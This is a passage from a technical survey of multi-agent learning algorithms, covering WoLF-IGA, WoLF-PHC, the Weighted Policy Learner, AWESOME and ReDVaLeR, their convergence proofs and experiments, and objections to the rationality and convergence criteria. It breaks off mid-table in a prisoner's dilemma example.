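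The theorem concerns infinitesimal gradient ascent (IGA), the limit of gradient ascent as the step size goes to zero. Singh and colleagues sketch a proof that the theorem also holds for finite steps that shrink at a suitable rate, for example in proportion to $k^{-2/3}$ at step $k$. With a constant step size $\eta$, the policies in matching pennies no longer circle the equilibrium as they do under IGA. Each simultaneous update multiplies their squared distance from the equilibrium by $1 + 16\eta^2$, so they spiral outwards until they hit the boundary.

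### A slow step when winning, a fast one when losing

In *Convergence of Gradient Dynamics with a Variable Learning Rate* (2001), Bowling and Veloso changed the size of the gradient steps but not their direction. Their "Win or Learn Fast" (WoLF) principle has a player take small steps while it is winning and large ones while it is losing. A losing player has reason to adapt quickly, while a winning player should be cautious because its opponent will probably change soon. The principle is still in use. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) lists it among the ways to reduce the problem of a changing environment, since a slower learner is a more predictable opponent for a faster one.

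In the theoretical version, WoLF-IGA, each player $i$ picks an equilibrium and takes its own policy from it, $\pi_i^e$, as a yardstick. The player is winning if its current policy earns more against the opponent's current policy than the yardstick would:

$$V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) > V_i(\pi_i^e, \pi_{-i}).$$

It multiplies its gradient by $\ell_{\min}$ if it is winning and by a larger number, $\ell_{\max}$, if it is not.

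In matching pennies, the yardstick earns zero against any opponent, and player 1's current policy earns $4xy$. Player 1 is therefore winning when $x$ and $y$ have the same sign, and player 2 is winning when the signs differ. Player 1's $x$ moves in the direction of $y$, so player 1 is winning exactly when its policy is moving away from the equilibrium, and the same is true of player 2. Each player therefore moves away from the equilibrium slowly and returns toward it quickly.

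Suppose the pair starts at $x = 0$, $y = d$. Player 1 begins to favour heads, since player 2 does, and it is winning. During this quarter turn,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 4\ell_{\min}\, y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -4\ell_{\max}\, x.$$

The quantity $\ell_{\max} x^2 + \ell_{\min} y^2$ now stays constant, as one can check by differentiating it, so the path is part of an ellipse. At the start the quantity is $\ell_{\min} d^2$. At the end of the quarter turn $y = 0$, so $\ell_{\max} x^2 = \ell_{\min} d^2$ and

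$$x = d\sqrt{\frac{\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}}}.$$

Then player 2 starts winning, the two rates change places, and the next quarter turn shrinks the distance by the same factor. After four quarter turns the distance is $d\,(\ell_{\min}/\ell_{\max})^2$. The next table follows one full turn with $\ell_{\min}/\ell_{\max} = 1/2$, starting from $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.9$:

| Quarter turn | Winning, so moving slowly | $p$ at the end | $q$ at the end | Distance from equilibrium |
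|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Player 1 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Second | Player 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Third | Player 1 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Fourth | Player 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

A quarter of the original distance of 0.4 remains. With a ratio of one half, less than a thousandth of the original distance would remain after five full turns.

Bowling and Veloso proved that if both players in any two-player, two-action repeated game follow WoLF-IGA with $\ell_{\max} > \ell_{\min}$, their policies converge to a Nash equilibrium. Most of the proof repeats that of Singh and colleagues, which depends only on the direction of the gradients. The new argument covers the games in which gradient ascent makes the policies cycle, where the paths consist of quarter-ellipses as above.

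A corollary in Bowling's thesis shows that when the players have different rates, each full turn in the cycling games multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by the product of their ratios $\ell_{\min}/\ell_{\max}$. Only one player therefore needs to use WoLF. If a player with a ratio of one half meets an ordinary gradient ascender, whose ratio is 1, half the distance remains after a full turn, compared with a quarter when both players have a ratio of one half.

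The theorem applies only to two players with two actions each, taking infinitesimal steps. A player must also know its own payoffs and an equilibrium, and must observe its opponent's action probabilities, whereas in most settings it would see at best the action chosen. Conitzer and Sandholm later achieved both properties in all repeated games with a different algorithm. Banerjee and Peng (2002), in *Convergent Gradient Ascent in General-Sum Games*, also found drawbacks in the convergence properties of WoLF-IGA and proposed a more accurate version that is guaranteed to converge in self-play or against IGA.

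The exact test for winning matters too. A player might instead compare its current payoff with what it would get if both players were at equilibrium. In zero-sum games with mixed equilibria the two tests agree, but in general-sum games they can differ. Bowling's example is this game, which he later called the "tricky game" (player 1's payoff comes first):

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
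| **Player 1: A** | 0, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Player 1: B** | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose A half the time. Suppose player 1 currently chooses A with probability 0.1 and player 2 with probability 0.9. Player 1 earns 1.02 on average, while its equilibrium policy would earn only 0.7 against this opponent, so player 1 is winning under the WoLF-IGA test. But it would earn 1.5 if both players were at equilibrium (the thesis gives 2, apparently a slip), so it is losing under the other test. Player 1's gradient points towards choosing A even less often, away from the equilibrium. The other test would make it move that way quickly, but convergence needs it to move slowly.

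### Policy hill-climbing and WoLF-PHC

Bowling and Veloso (2002), in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, combined the theorem with experiments on a practical algorithm for stochastic games. It builds on policy hill-climbing, or PHC, which keeps two tables: the Q-values of ordinary Q-learning, and a mixed policy $\pi(s, a)$ that starts out uniform. At each step the agent does the following:

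1. It draws an action from its policy in the current state, with some exploration.
2. It updates the Q-value of that action with the usual Q-learning rule.
3. It raises the probability of the action with the highest Q-value by up to $\delta$, and takes this amount in equal shares from the other actions, never pushing a probability below zero.

Suppose the agent plays rock-paper-scissors, choosing rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2, and its Q-values are 0 for rock, 0.2 for paper and −0.2 for scissors. With $\delta = 0.02$, the probability of paper rises to 0.32, while rock falls to 0.49 and scissors to 0.19. With a very large $\delta$, the policy switches immediately to the action with the highest Q-value, and the algorithm is plain Q-learning.

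Like Q-learning, PHC is rational because its policy moves towards a best response once its Q-values are accurate enough. It can represent a mixed equilibrium, but it doesn't tend to stop at one.

WoLF-PHC replaces $\delta$ with two step sizes, $\delta_w$ for winning and a larger $\delta_l$ for losing. The agent doesn't know an equilibrium policy, so it uses its own average policy $\bar\pi$ as the yardstick. It counts its visits to each state in $C(s)$, and after each visit it updates the average for every action $a$:

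$$\bar\pi(s,a) \leftarrow \bar\pi(s,a) + \frac{1}{C(s)}\bigl(\pi(s,a) - \bar\pi(s,a)\bigr).$$

It then counts itself as winning if

$$\sum_a \pi(s,a)\,Q(s,a) > \sum_a \bar\pi(s,a)\,Q(s,a).$$

In the example, the current policy is worth $0.3 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.02$. Suppose the agent's average policy has been rock 0.3, paper 0.5 and scissors 0.2, which is worth $0.5 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.06$. The current policy is worth less, so the agent is losing and uses $\delta_l$. If the average policy were worth less than 0.02, the agent would use $\delta_w$.

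The average policy is a reasonable substitute for the equilibrium in games where play circles around it. In matching pennies, for example, the average over a full turn is exactly the equilibrium. *Mutation-Bias Learning in Games* (Bauer, Alonso and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar explanation from evolutionary game theory. Under the replicator dynamics, a standard model of how strategies spread in a population, the time-average of the strategies converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games, though the strategies themselves may not.

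Like Q-learning, WoLF-PHC needs no information about the other agents. It is still rational, because WoLF affects only how fast the policy changes.

The theorem about WoLF-IGA doesn't cover WoLF-PHC. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists WoLF-PHC as convergent in two-by-two games in a comparison table, but the proof it cites is for WoLF-IGA. The two algorithms use different information, and their steps also differ. WoLF-IGA's gradient step gets smaller as the opponent nears equilibrium, while WoLF-PHC's hill-climbing step has the same size everywhere. If Q-values were always exact and steps tiny, the policies of two hill-climbers in matching pennies would trace a diamond instead of a circle. WoLF would shrink the diamond by a factor of $\delta_w/\delta_l$ in each quarter turn, compared with $\sqrt{\delta_w/\delta_l}$ for the circle under WoLF-IGA. In practice, Q-values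 lag behind the opponent's policy, and neither calculation allows for that.

### The experiments

Bowling's thesis describes the tests in detail. He set the step sizes by hand with little tuning, let them decay, and kept exploration at 5 per cent throughout. He used a ratio $\delta_l/\delta_w$ of 2 in the matrix games, to make convergence slow enough to see, and 4 in the games with several states.

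PHC kept circling the equilibrium in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors over a million rounds of self-play. WoLF-PHC spiralled in towards it, much as the theory of WoLF-IGA predicts. Bowling plotted single runs and reported that his many other runs looked very similar.

In Junling Hu's gridworld, a general-sum game, two agents start in two corners and try to reach a goal square on the opposite wall. A move north from a starting corner succeeds only half the time. The game has two deterministic equilibria. In each, one agent first moves sideways and the other tries to go north. In the run that Bowling shows, WoLF-PHC settled on one of these within 100,000 steps. Plain PHC gave similar results, so this game is evidence only that WoLF does no harm. Bowling concluded that hill-climbing has trouble mainly in competitive games.

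The largest test was grid soccer, a zero-sum game that Michael Littman had used for minimax-Q. Any deterministic policy in it can be beaten every time, so players must randomize their actions. Bowling trained each algorithm in self-play for a million steps, then froze the learned policy and trained a Q-learning challenger to beat it. An equilibrium policy would win half its games against its challenger, so a result closer to 50 per cent means a policy closer to equilibrium. Because an oscillating learner might happen to be tested when its policy was good, Bowling continued the training for another 250,000 steps, tested the policy after every 50,000, and kept the worst result. He averaged the results over fifty training runs for each algorithm.

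WoLF-PHC did better than PHC with either the large or the small step size, and the ordering was statistically significant. Neither size alone gave this benefit, so it came from switching between them at the right times. Doubling the training brought WoLF-PHC closer to equilibrium, while PHC showed no significant improvement even with three million steps. Littman had reported that minimax-Q won 37.5 per cent of its games in a similar experiment, and Bowling judged that WoLF-PHC converged at about the same speed, though he cautioned that the two experiments used different learning-rate schedules.

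WoLF-PHC was also tested with three players and against different learners. In a three-player version of matching pennies, it failed to converge with a ratio $\delta_l/\delta_w$ of 2 but converged with a ratio of 3. Bowling explains that a change in one player's policy takes longer to affect that player's own incentives when it must pass through an extra player. He suggested letting the ratio grow without limit, for example with $\delta_l = 1/t^{0.9}$ and $\delta_w = 1/t$. When WoLF-PHC played PHC in rock-paper-scissors, both policies converged, though more slowly than with two WoLF players. In soccer, training against PHC or Q-learning brought WoLF-PHC comparatively close to equilibrium, and more training brought it closer.

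Bowling says that none of these results proves convergence. WoLF-PHC has been proven rational, but the evidence that it converges comes from finite runs in a few games.

### Where WoLF-PHC fails

The tricky game is a counterexample with only two players and two actions. Abdallah and Lesser (2008), in *A Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Algorithm with Non-linear Dynamics*, ran WoLF-PHC on this game ten times. The algorithm did not converge, although it came close to the equilibrium in matching pennies. They kept the step sizes constant because they held that agents in a changing system should never stop learning, so their test was harsher than Bowling's. But they report that the failure agrees with Bowling and Veloso's own findings. The theorem guarantees that WoLF-IGA converges in this game, so the failure must come from the approximations in WoLF-PHC, the practical version.

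Adding actions can also prevent convergence. Bauer and colleagues tested WoLF-PHC in self-play on versions of rock-paper-scissors with three, five and nine actions. It approached the equilibrium with three and five, but with nine its policies stalled near the boundary, where some actions have almost no probability. Nothing in the structure of the larger game suggested this would happen. As they acknowledge, different step sizes might restore convergence, but without a theory of the algorithm there is no way to know which ones to try.

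Their own, simpler algorithm did approach the equilibrium with nine actions. It adds a small pull towards a fixed mixed policy to each update, which makes it possible to analyse the dynamics in advance. But it converges only to the neighbourhood of an equilibrium, and more slowly than WoLF-PHC in the games where both succeed. All the algorithms they tested, including WoLF-PHC, failed in three-player matching pennies, though Bowling's results suggest that a larger ratio of step sizes might have let WoLF-PHC converge.

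### The Weighted Policy Learner

Abdallah and Lesser blamed the yardstick: an agent that doesn't know the game can't tell reliably whether it is doing better than its equilibrium policy would. Their Weighted Policy Learner (WPL) does without one. Let $g(a)$ be the agent's estimate of how fast its expected payoff rises with the probability of action $a$. The algorithm changes that probability by

$$\Delta\pi(a) = \eta\, g(a) \times \begin{cases} \pi(a) & \text{if } g(a) < 0,\\ 1 - \pi(a) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

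and then adjusts the result, if necessary, to keep it a valid policy with a little exploration. If a player in matching pennies shows heads with probability 0.8, an upward step has weight 0.2 and a downward step has weight 0.8. For gradients of the same size, the player therefore returns towards one half four times as fast as it moves away. The effect resembles WoLF, but the agent needs to know only the values of its own actions.

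The explanation is less convincing for an equilibrium probability near 0 or 1. If the equilibrium is at 0.9, a player at 0.8 moves towards it slowly and away from it fast. Abdallah and Lesser couldn't prove convergence, because the equations of WPL are non-linear and they found no closed-form solution. Instead, they solved the equations numerically for a hundred positions of the equilibrium, with 157 starting points each, and the policies spiralled into the equilibrium every time.

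In simulations, WPL converged in the tricky game and in Shapley's game, a three-action relative of rock-paper-scissors in which at most one player scores in each round. GIGA-WoLF, a later algorithm in the WoLF family, kept oscillating in Shapley's game. In a larger simulation, a hundred agents on a grid carried out tasks or passed them to their neighbours, each learning only from its own rewards. The average task took about 70 time units with WPL and about 100 with GIGA-WoLF. This test measured the system's performance, not whether the agents' policies had reached an equilibrium.

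WPL is sensitive to a second parameter, the step size $\alpha$ for its estimates of the actions' values. In Shapley's game it converged with $\alpha = 1$, a setting that makes each estimate equal to the latest reward from that action. In another game, whose equilibrium probabilities are 0.15 and 0.85, WPL reached policies far from equilibrium with $\alpha = 1$ and close to it with $\alpha = 0.01$.

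Abdallah and Lesser work through an example from this second game in which the opponent follows a fixed strategy, choosing its first action with probability 0.7. The learner's first action is then worth 1.255 on average and its second 1.105, so its only best response is to choose the first action every time. With $\alpha = 1$, the learner instead converges to choosing it with a probability of about 0.75, which means it is not rational.

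## The AWESOME algorithm and all repeated games

The convergence theorem for WoLF-IGA covers only two players with two actions each, who take infinitesimal steps and see each other's mixed strategies (their action probabilities). Conitzer and Sandholm removed all four restrictions with AWESOME ("Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium"), an algorithm they published in 2003 and, in a fuller version, in 2007. They proved that it has both properties in every repeated game with finitely many players and actions, even though each player sees only the others' actions.

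AWESOME still assumes that the game has only one state, that the players know its payoffs in advance, and that each player can compute a Nash equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm suggest that if the players didn't know the game but could all see one another's payoffs, AWESOME players might first explore it together. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell had proved in 2003 that, at least in continuous time, convergence to Nash equilibrium requires some knowledge of the others' payoffs. In 2007 nobody knew whether any method could compute an equilibrium quickly in every game, but existing programs could handle reasonably large games.

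### Two hypotheses and a restart

Before the first round, an AWESOME player computes an equilibrium $\pi^*$, which includes a policy $\pi_j^*$ for every player $j$. It then plays in blocks of rounds called epochs and keeps its policy fixed within each. Let $h_j^t(a)$ be the share of rounds in epoch $t$ in which player $j$ took action $a$. At the end of each epoch, the AWESOME player uses these shares to test one of two hypotheses.

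The equilibrium hypothesis is that everyone is playing their part of $\pi^*$. The player rejects it if, for any player $j$ and action $a$,

$$|h_j^t(a) - \pi_j^*(a)| > \varepsilon_e^t.$$

The stationarity hypothesis is that everyone's policy is staying the same, whatever it is. The player rejects this one if the shares have changed too much since the previous epoch:

$$|h_j^t(a) - h_j^{t-1}(a)| > \varepsilon_s^t.$$

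The procedure, which Conitzer and Sandholm give in pseudocode, runs as follows:

1. Play the equilibrium policy for an epoch, and continue with it for as long as the equilibrium hypothesis survives.
2. When it fails, draw one action at random and play only that action in the next epoch.
3. At the end of that epoch and each later one, work out which action would earn the most against the others' observed shares. Switch to it if the gain is more than $n|A|\varepsilon_s^{t+1}\mu$, where $n$ is the number of players, $|A|$ is the largest number of actions any player has, and $\mu$ is the difference between the player's best and worst payoffs.
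4. From the second of these epochs onwards, also test the stationarity hypothesis. If it fails, forget everything except $\pi^*$ and return to step 1, with the epoch counter back at zero.

The player starts from the equilibrium hypothesis because otherwise, near a mixed equilibrium, a chance imbalance in the opponent's play would make the player switch to a single action. The margin in step 3 keeps the player from switching between tied best responses.

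The player applies both tests to its own actions as well as to everyone else's. If it switches from rock to paper in step 3, its own share of paper jumps from 0 to 1, so the stationarity hypothesis fails an epoch later and the player restarts, although in the first epochs a tolerance of 1 or more could let the jump pass. An AWESOME player therefore normally settles on a best response when the random draw in step 2 happens to pick one, rather than by switching to it. The convergence proof relies on such a draw eventually occurring.

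### Why the tolerances shrink and the epochs grow

One problem with constant tolerances and epoch lengths is false alarms. Even when a player follows the equilibrium perfectly, the action frequencies in an epoch will occasionally differ from the equilibrium's by more than the tolerance. If the chance of this were 1 per cent in every epoch, the chance of getting through a thousand epochs without a false alarm would be about 0.00004, and in unlimited play an alarm would be certain. Each alarm leads to a random action, so the policy would never converge.

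The other problem is that small deviations would go unnoticed. With a tolerance of 0.05, an opponent who plays rock with probability 0.37 and the other two actions with probability 0.315 each would usually pass for an equilibrium player. The learner would then miss the 0.055 a round that it could earn by playing paper.

Conitzer and Sandholm's solution is to shrink the tolerances to zero while lengthening the epochs so quickly that false alarms become rarer all the same. They calculate the necessary length from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity $X$ can be far from its mean:

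$$P(|X - E(X)| \ge c) \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{c^2}.$$

If a player's policy is fixed, the share of $N$ rounds in which it takes a given action has a variance of at most $1/(4N)$. The chance that this share is off by $\varepsilon/2$ or more is therefore at most

$$\frac{1/(4N)}{(\varepsilon/2)^2} = \frac{1}{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the shares in two successive epochs are both within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true probability, they can't differ from each other by more than $\varepsilon$, so there is no alarm. With $A_\Sigma$ actions in total over all players, the chance of an error that large anywhere in the epoch is at most $A_\Sigma/(N\varepsilon^2)$. Conitzer and Sandholm set $\varepsilon_e^t = \varepsilon_s^{t+1}$ and choose the epoch length

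$$N^t = \left\lceil \frac{A_\Sigma}{\left(1 - 2^{-1/t^2}\right)(\varepsilon_e^t)^2} \right\rceil,$$

which gives epoch $t$ a chance of at least $2^{-1/t^2}$ of being free of such errors. The chance that every epoch from the first onwards is free of them is then at least

$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-1/t^2} = 2^{-(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots)} = 2^{-\pi^2/6} \approx 0.32.$$

Against stationary opponents, a player who has left the equilibrium must also draw a best response in step 2, which happens with probability at least $1/|A|$. With three actions, each restart thus has at least a one in ten chance of being the last. So, with probability 1, the player restarts only finitely often.

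It remains to show that the player can stop restarting only at a best response. If the others aren't playing $\pi^*$, the shrinking tolerance $\varepsilon_e^t$ eventually falls below the discrepancy between their play and $\pi^*$, and the player rejects the equilibrium hypothesis. If the player has drawn an inferior action, the margin in step 3 eventually falls below the loss from playing it, so the player switches and restarts.

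### A run against a stationary opponent

Consider again the opponent who plays rock with probability 0.8 and paper and scissors with probability 0.1 each. In their experiments Conitzer and Sandholm used $\varepsilon_s^t = 1/t$, which makes $\varepsilon_e^t = 1/(t+1)$. The two players have six actions between them, so epoch 1 lasts $6/(0.5 \times 0.25) = 48$ rounds. The brief epoch 0 has a tolerance of 1, so nobody can fail its test. A typical run with a lucky draw then looks like this:

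| Epoch | Rounds | Learner plays | Opponent's share of rock | Largest discrepancy | Tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | Equilibrium | 38 of 48 | 0.46 from equilibrium | 0.50 | Stays at equilibrium |
| 2 | 340 | Equilibrium | 272 of 340 | 0.47 from equilibrium | 0.33 | Rejects equilibrium, draws paper |
| 3 | 1,296 | Paper | 1,037 of 1,296 | No test | None | Keeps paper |
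| 4 | 3,539 | Paper | 2,824 of 3,539 | Under 0.01 from epoch 3 | 0.25 | Keeps paper |

From epoch 3 the learner earns 0.7 a round on average, and it will probably play paper forever.

Two times in three, however, the draw at the end of epoch 2 is rock or scissors. The margin for switching is $2 \times 3 \times 2/(t+1) = 12/(t+1)$, which in the early epochs is larger than any possible gain. A learner that draws scissors would gain 1.4 a round by changing to paper, but the margin stays above that until epoch 8, after about 100,000 rounds. By then it has lost around 70,000 points. A learner that draws rock would gain only 0.7 a round, so it doesn't switch until epoch 17, after more than three million rounds. In either case the learner plays paper for one epoch, restarts because its own play has changed, and eventually draws again.

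The theorem sets no limit on such delays. Conitzer and Sandholm left open which schedules converge fast and whether a player has to forget everything when it restarts. They concede that forgetting everything may be wasteful, but it simplifies the proof.

### Why a player tests its own actions

In self-play, all AWESOME players see the same actions and each tests everyone, including itself, so they all reach the same conclusion at the same moment. If players tested only the others, player 2 could follow the equilibrium and still, by chance, play an epoch of actions that looked far from it. Player 1 would then abandon the equilibrium, but player 2 would have no reason to. When player 2 noticed the change and reacted, player 1 would see player 2's play change, and the two could end up in different epochs with different tolerances. Because an AWESOME player also tests itself, player 2 detects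 its own apparent deviation and abandons the equilibrium at the same time as player 1.

Because the players stay synchronised, the proof for self-play resembles the one for stationary opponents. After each restart, there is a positive probability that no false alarm ever occurs and everyone plays $\pi^*$ forever. After a false alarm, each player draws a single action. If those actions do not form an equilibrium, some player eventually switches and everyone restarts.

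The players may thus settle on an equilibrium other than the one they computed. In a one-shot version of the doorway, a robot could earn 2 for going first and 1 for going second, with both earning 0 if they make the same choice. In the mixed equilibrium, each robot goes with probability two thirds. If the robots start from this equilibrium and a false alarm occurs, one may draw "go" and the other "wait". Each action is a best response to the other, so neither robot changes again.

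### The comparison with fictitious play

Conitzer and Sandholm compared AWESOME with fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors and Shapley's game, with 2,500 rounds in each test. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, a player always plays the best response to the opponent's past frequencies of play. Against an opponent who played the first two actions with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, fictitious play found the best response very quickly. AWESOME took longer because it first had to reject the equilibrium hypothesis, but they report that it played the best response from then on.

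Both methods did well in self-play in rock-paper-scissors. The long-run frequencies of fictitious play approached one third for each action, though a fictitious player never randomises. In Shapley's game, fictitious play went through longer and longer cycles, until it was playing a single action for 500 rounds at a time. AWESOME stayed at equilibrium in both games, but it had started there and never rejected the equilibrium hypothesis. These runs therefore show that its tests avoided false alarms, but not how the players recover from one.

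AWESOME's quick success against the stationary opponent is puzzling. With two players and three actions each, step 3 allows no switch until $\varepsilon_s^{t+1}$ is below one sixth, which takes far more than 2,500 rounds on the published schedule. Either AWESOME drew the best response at the first attempt in both games, a chance of one in nine, or the program differed from the pseudocode. Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, give some reason to suspect that the program differed. They wrote their own version from the pseudocode, and against a random opponent its rewards differed significantly from the original program's in three games out of ten, for reasons they couldn't find.

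In their own, much larger experiment, Zawadzki and colleagues had eleven algorithms play one another in 600 two-player games from thirteen families, for 100,000 rounds each, and averaged the rewards from the last 10,000. Fictitious play was among the statistically best algorithms in six families and AWESOME in three, though AWESOME largely avoided the low rewards that fictitious play earned against copies of itself. Plain Q-learning was among the best in ten families, and only one other algorithm matched its overall average. These results don't contradict the theorems, because the two criteria don't guarantee high rewards within 100,000 rounds, but they suggest that meeting the criteria has limited benefit over that many rounds.

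### ReDVaLeR

The algorithm that matched Q-learning belongs to a different line of work. Banerjee and Peng (2004), in *Performance Bounded Reinforcement Learning in Strategic Interactions*, presented ReDVaLeR, which also learns best responses to stationary opponents and converges to equilibrium in self-play in games of any size. It is a gradient method in the tradition of WoLF-IGA, based on the replicator dynamics. Player $i$ changes the probability of action $a$ at the rate

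$$\frac{d\pi_i(a)}{dt} = \pi_i(a)\left[\ell_i(a)\,V_i(a) - \sum_b \ell_i(b)\,\pi_i(b)\,V_i(b)\right],$$

where $V_i(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ against the others' current policies, and payoffs are never negative. In self-play, the learning rate $\ell_i(a)$ is $1 + \sigma$ if the player uses the action less than it would at equilibrium, and $1 - \sigma$ otherwise. The convergence proof sets $\sigma = 1$. An overused action then has a learning rate of zero, so its probability can only fall.

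A player must see the others' mixed strategies to compute $V_i(a)$, so ReDVaLeR keeps WoLF-IGA's assumption that these are visible, along with its infinitesimal steps. Conitzer and Sandholm stress how much this visibility helps. A player can check whether the others' policies have changed, then aim for a best response if they haven't and for equilibrium if they have. AWESOME can't do this, because the frequencies it observes vary from epoch to epoch even when the policies are fixed.

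In *Unifying Convergence and No-regret in Multiagent Learning*, Banerjee and Peng later named two further strong assumptions behind ReDVaLeR. It must be able to tell copies of itself from other changing opponents, and all the copies must know their parts of the same equilibrium. Their next algorithm, RVσ(t), which did so well in the large experiment, needs neither assumption. It reduces $\sigma$ over time, and each player needs to know only its own part of any equilibrium. In exchange, the proof of convergence covers fewer games, namely those with two players and two actions each, and those whose only equilibrium has every player using all its actions. *Generalized multiagent learning with performance bound* (2007) describes the same trade-off between knowing the type of opponent and covering more games.

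### The shared equilibrium

AWESOME, like ReDVaLeR, requires its players to agree on an equilibrium. Banerjee and Peng object that an AWESOME player must know all of $\pi^*$, including the other players' parts, and that in games with several equilibria all the players must assume the same one.

If the players compute different equilibria, AWESOME may never converge, as a small game shows. Two players each choose one of two tables and show heads or tails there. If they choose the same table, they play matching pennies, and if they choose different tables, each loses five dollars. The game has an equilibrium at each table and a third in which the players choose their tables at random. Suppose player 1 has computed the equilibrium at the first table and player 2 the one at the second. Each soon sees that the other isn't playing as expected and rejects the equilibrium hypothesis. Each then draws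 a single action, but no pair of single actions is an equilibrium, because one player would always want to change. They therefore restart with the same two incompatible plans, and the cycle repeats forever.

AWESOME's convergence in self-play thus depends partly on the designer choosing an equilibrium before play begins, a choice that agents learning independently would have to make for themselves. In 2003, Conitzer and Sandholm defended this assumption as reasonable because the players share the same algorithm. In 2007, they called it "at least somewhat reasonable". Zawadzki and colleagues implemented it by having every AWESOME player use the first equilibrium that a standard program found. This works if all the players run the same program on the same description of the game, with the actions listed in the same order.

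In a footnote, Conitzer and Sandholm also suggest a way to avoid the assumption in games with finitely many equilibria. Each player could choose an equilibrium at random after every restart, so that they sometimes choose the same one. In the game with two tables, the players would agree one time in three. But to choose among all the equilibria, a player generally has to find them all, which is practical only in relatively small games, as Zawadzki and colleagues note of another algorithm.

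## Objections to the two criteria, and the replies

AWESOME showed that an algorithm can meet both criteria in every repeated game, but from 2003 onwards a group at Stanford University disputed whether a designer should want such an algorithm. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called Bowling and Veloso's standard useful but weak, because it ignores that the agents are playing one long game rather than a string of separate ones. They and their colleagues added further objections over the next few years. Their 2006 article appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2007, with responses from economists and computer scientists in the same issue.

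Conitzer and Sandholm are the main defenders of the criteria, and much of their defence is that the criteria are only minimal. They grant that an algorithm with both properties might still be unsatisfactory, but claim that an algorithm lacking either one is unsatisfactory whatever its other merits. If the criteria are minimal in this sense, showing that a poor learner can meet them does not refute them, so a critic has to show that a good learner can fail them.

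### Opponents who never settle

Rationality constrains a learner only if all the other agents' policies converge to stationary ones. Shoham and colleagues argue that this can make the criterion too weak, since in many cases of interest those policies don't converge. Powers and Shoham suggested in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2004) that other classes of opponents may matter as much as stationary ones, or more. One such class contains every strategy that a finite automaton with at most $k$ states can play. The automaton chooses its action according to its internal state and changes state according to what happens in the game. An automaton with one state can play only a stationary policy, but two states are enough for tit-for-tat.

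Stationary opponents do exist, and Conitzer and Sandholm give handwritten programs and defective agents as examples. Agents may also "satisfice", meaning that they stick with any policy whose payoff they find acceptable. An agent with low enough standards will be content with any mixed policy, so a learner that can cope with every such agent must be able to find a best response to every stationary policy.

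This is a good reason to require rationality, but it doesn't address the premise that many other opponents never settle on a fixed strategy. Conitzer and Sandholm don't dispute that premise. They call it admirable to aim for low regret against every opponent, and they mention best responses to larger classes of opponents as another possible goal. Defenders of the criteria don't treat them as sufficient, so the objection holds only against people who do.

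### Mixed company

The two criteria also leave some cases uncovered. Rationality applies when all the other agents settle on stationary strategies, and convergence, as Bowling and Veloso and their successors mostly studied it, applies when all the others run the same algorithm. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006) point out in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* that a learner facing one copy of itself and one stationary agent has no guarantee. The same is true if even one opponent uses a non-stationary strategy different from the learner's own. An opponent can exploit this, as the program PHC-Exploiter does against hill-climbing learners.

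A single faulty player can prevent AWESOME players from ever settling, even if it has no effect on their payoffs. Suppose players 1 and 2 play matching pennies, while player 3 presses either a green button that pays it a dollar or a red one that pays nothing. Player 3's choice doesn't affect the other two players' payoffs. In the only equilibrium, players 1 and 2 randomise evenly and player 3 presses green. Now suppose players 1 and 2 run AWESOME and player 3 is a faulty program that always presses red. Players 1 and 2 detect that player 3 isn't following the equilibrium, so they reject the equilibrium hypothesis and each draw a single action. One of them then loses every round and eventually switches, which makes both restart. The cycle repeats indefinitely because player 3 is still pressing red.

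This contradicts neither theorem about AWESOME. Player 1's opponents aren't all stationary, because player 2 keeps changing, and they aren't all running AWESOME either.

A theorem about a particular pairing, such as Bowling's on WoLF-IGA against ordinary gradient ascent, can fill part of the gap. But each pairing needs its own theorem, and neither criterion requires one. Conitzer and Sandholm agree that convergence against a wider class of learners is desirable, so critics and defenders hardly differ on this point.

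### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

Agents play for a finite time, but the criteria don't limit how badly a learner may play before it settles, or how long settling may take. Powers and Shoham conclude that the criteria guarantee nothing about any actual match. For example, AWESOME can take millions of rounds to correct a simple mistake in rock-paper-scissors after an unlucky draw.

How serious this objection is depends on how an agent values the future. If it cares about its long-run average reward, losses over any finite period make no difference, however large they are. Conitzer and Sandholm find this an odd feature of the long-run average. With discounting, early rounds matter most. If $\gamma = 0.9$, all the rounds after the first 50 carry $0.9^{50}$, or about half a per cent, of the total weight. Bowling and Veloso's framework uses discounted rewards, so a learner can meet their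 criterion and still lose almost all the discounted reward it could have earned, as valued from the first round.

Experiments suggest that slow learning isn't inevitable. Powers and Shoham ran a tournament of 200,000-round matches on games from GAMUT, a standard test collection. In the last 20,000 rounds, all the adaptive learners, including WoLF-PHC and a form of Q-learning, did about equally well against the four stationary opponents. The result doesn't show how quickly they reached that level. It is also limited to particular games and opponents, whereas the critics want a bound known in advance.

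### The demand for an exact best response

Shoham and colleagues also argue that the criteria can be too strong. They say a learner can't find a precise best response unless its opponent's possible strategies are limited in some way, so a criterion that requires one is not feasible. If they are right, this objection is more damaging than the previous ones, because a criterion shouldn't require something no algorithm can do.

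The premise is correct for opponents in general. Take the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect (player 1's payoff comes first):

| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
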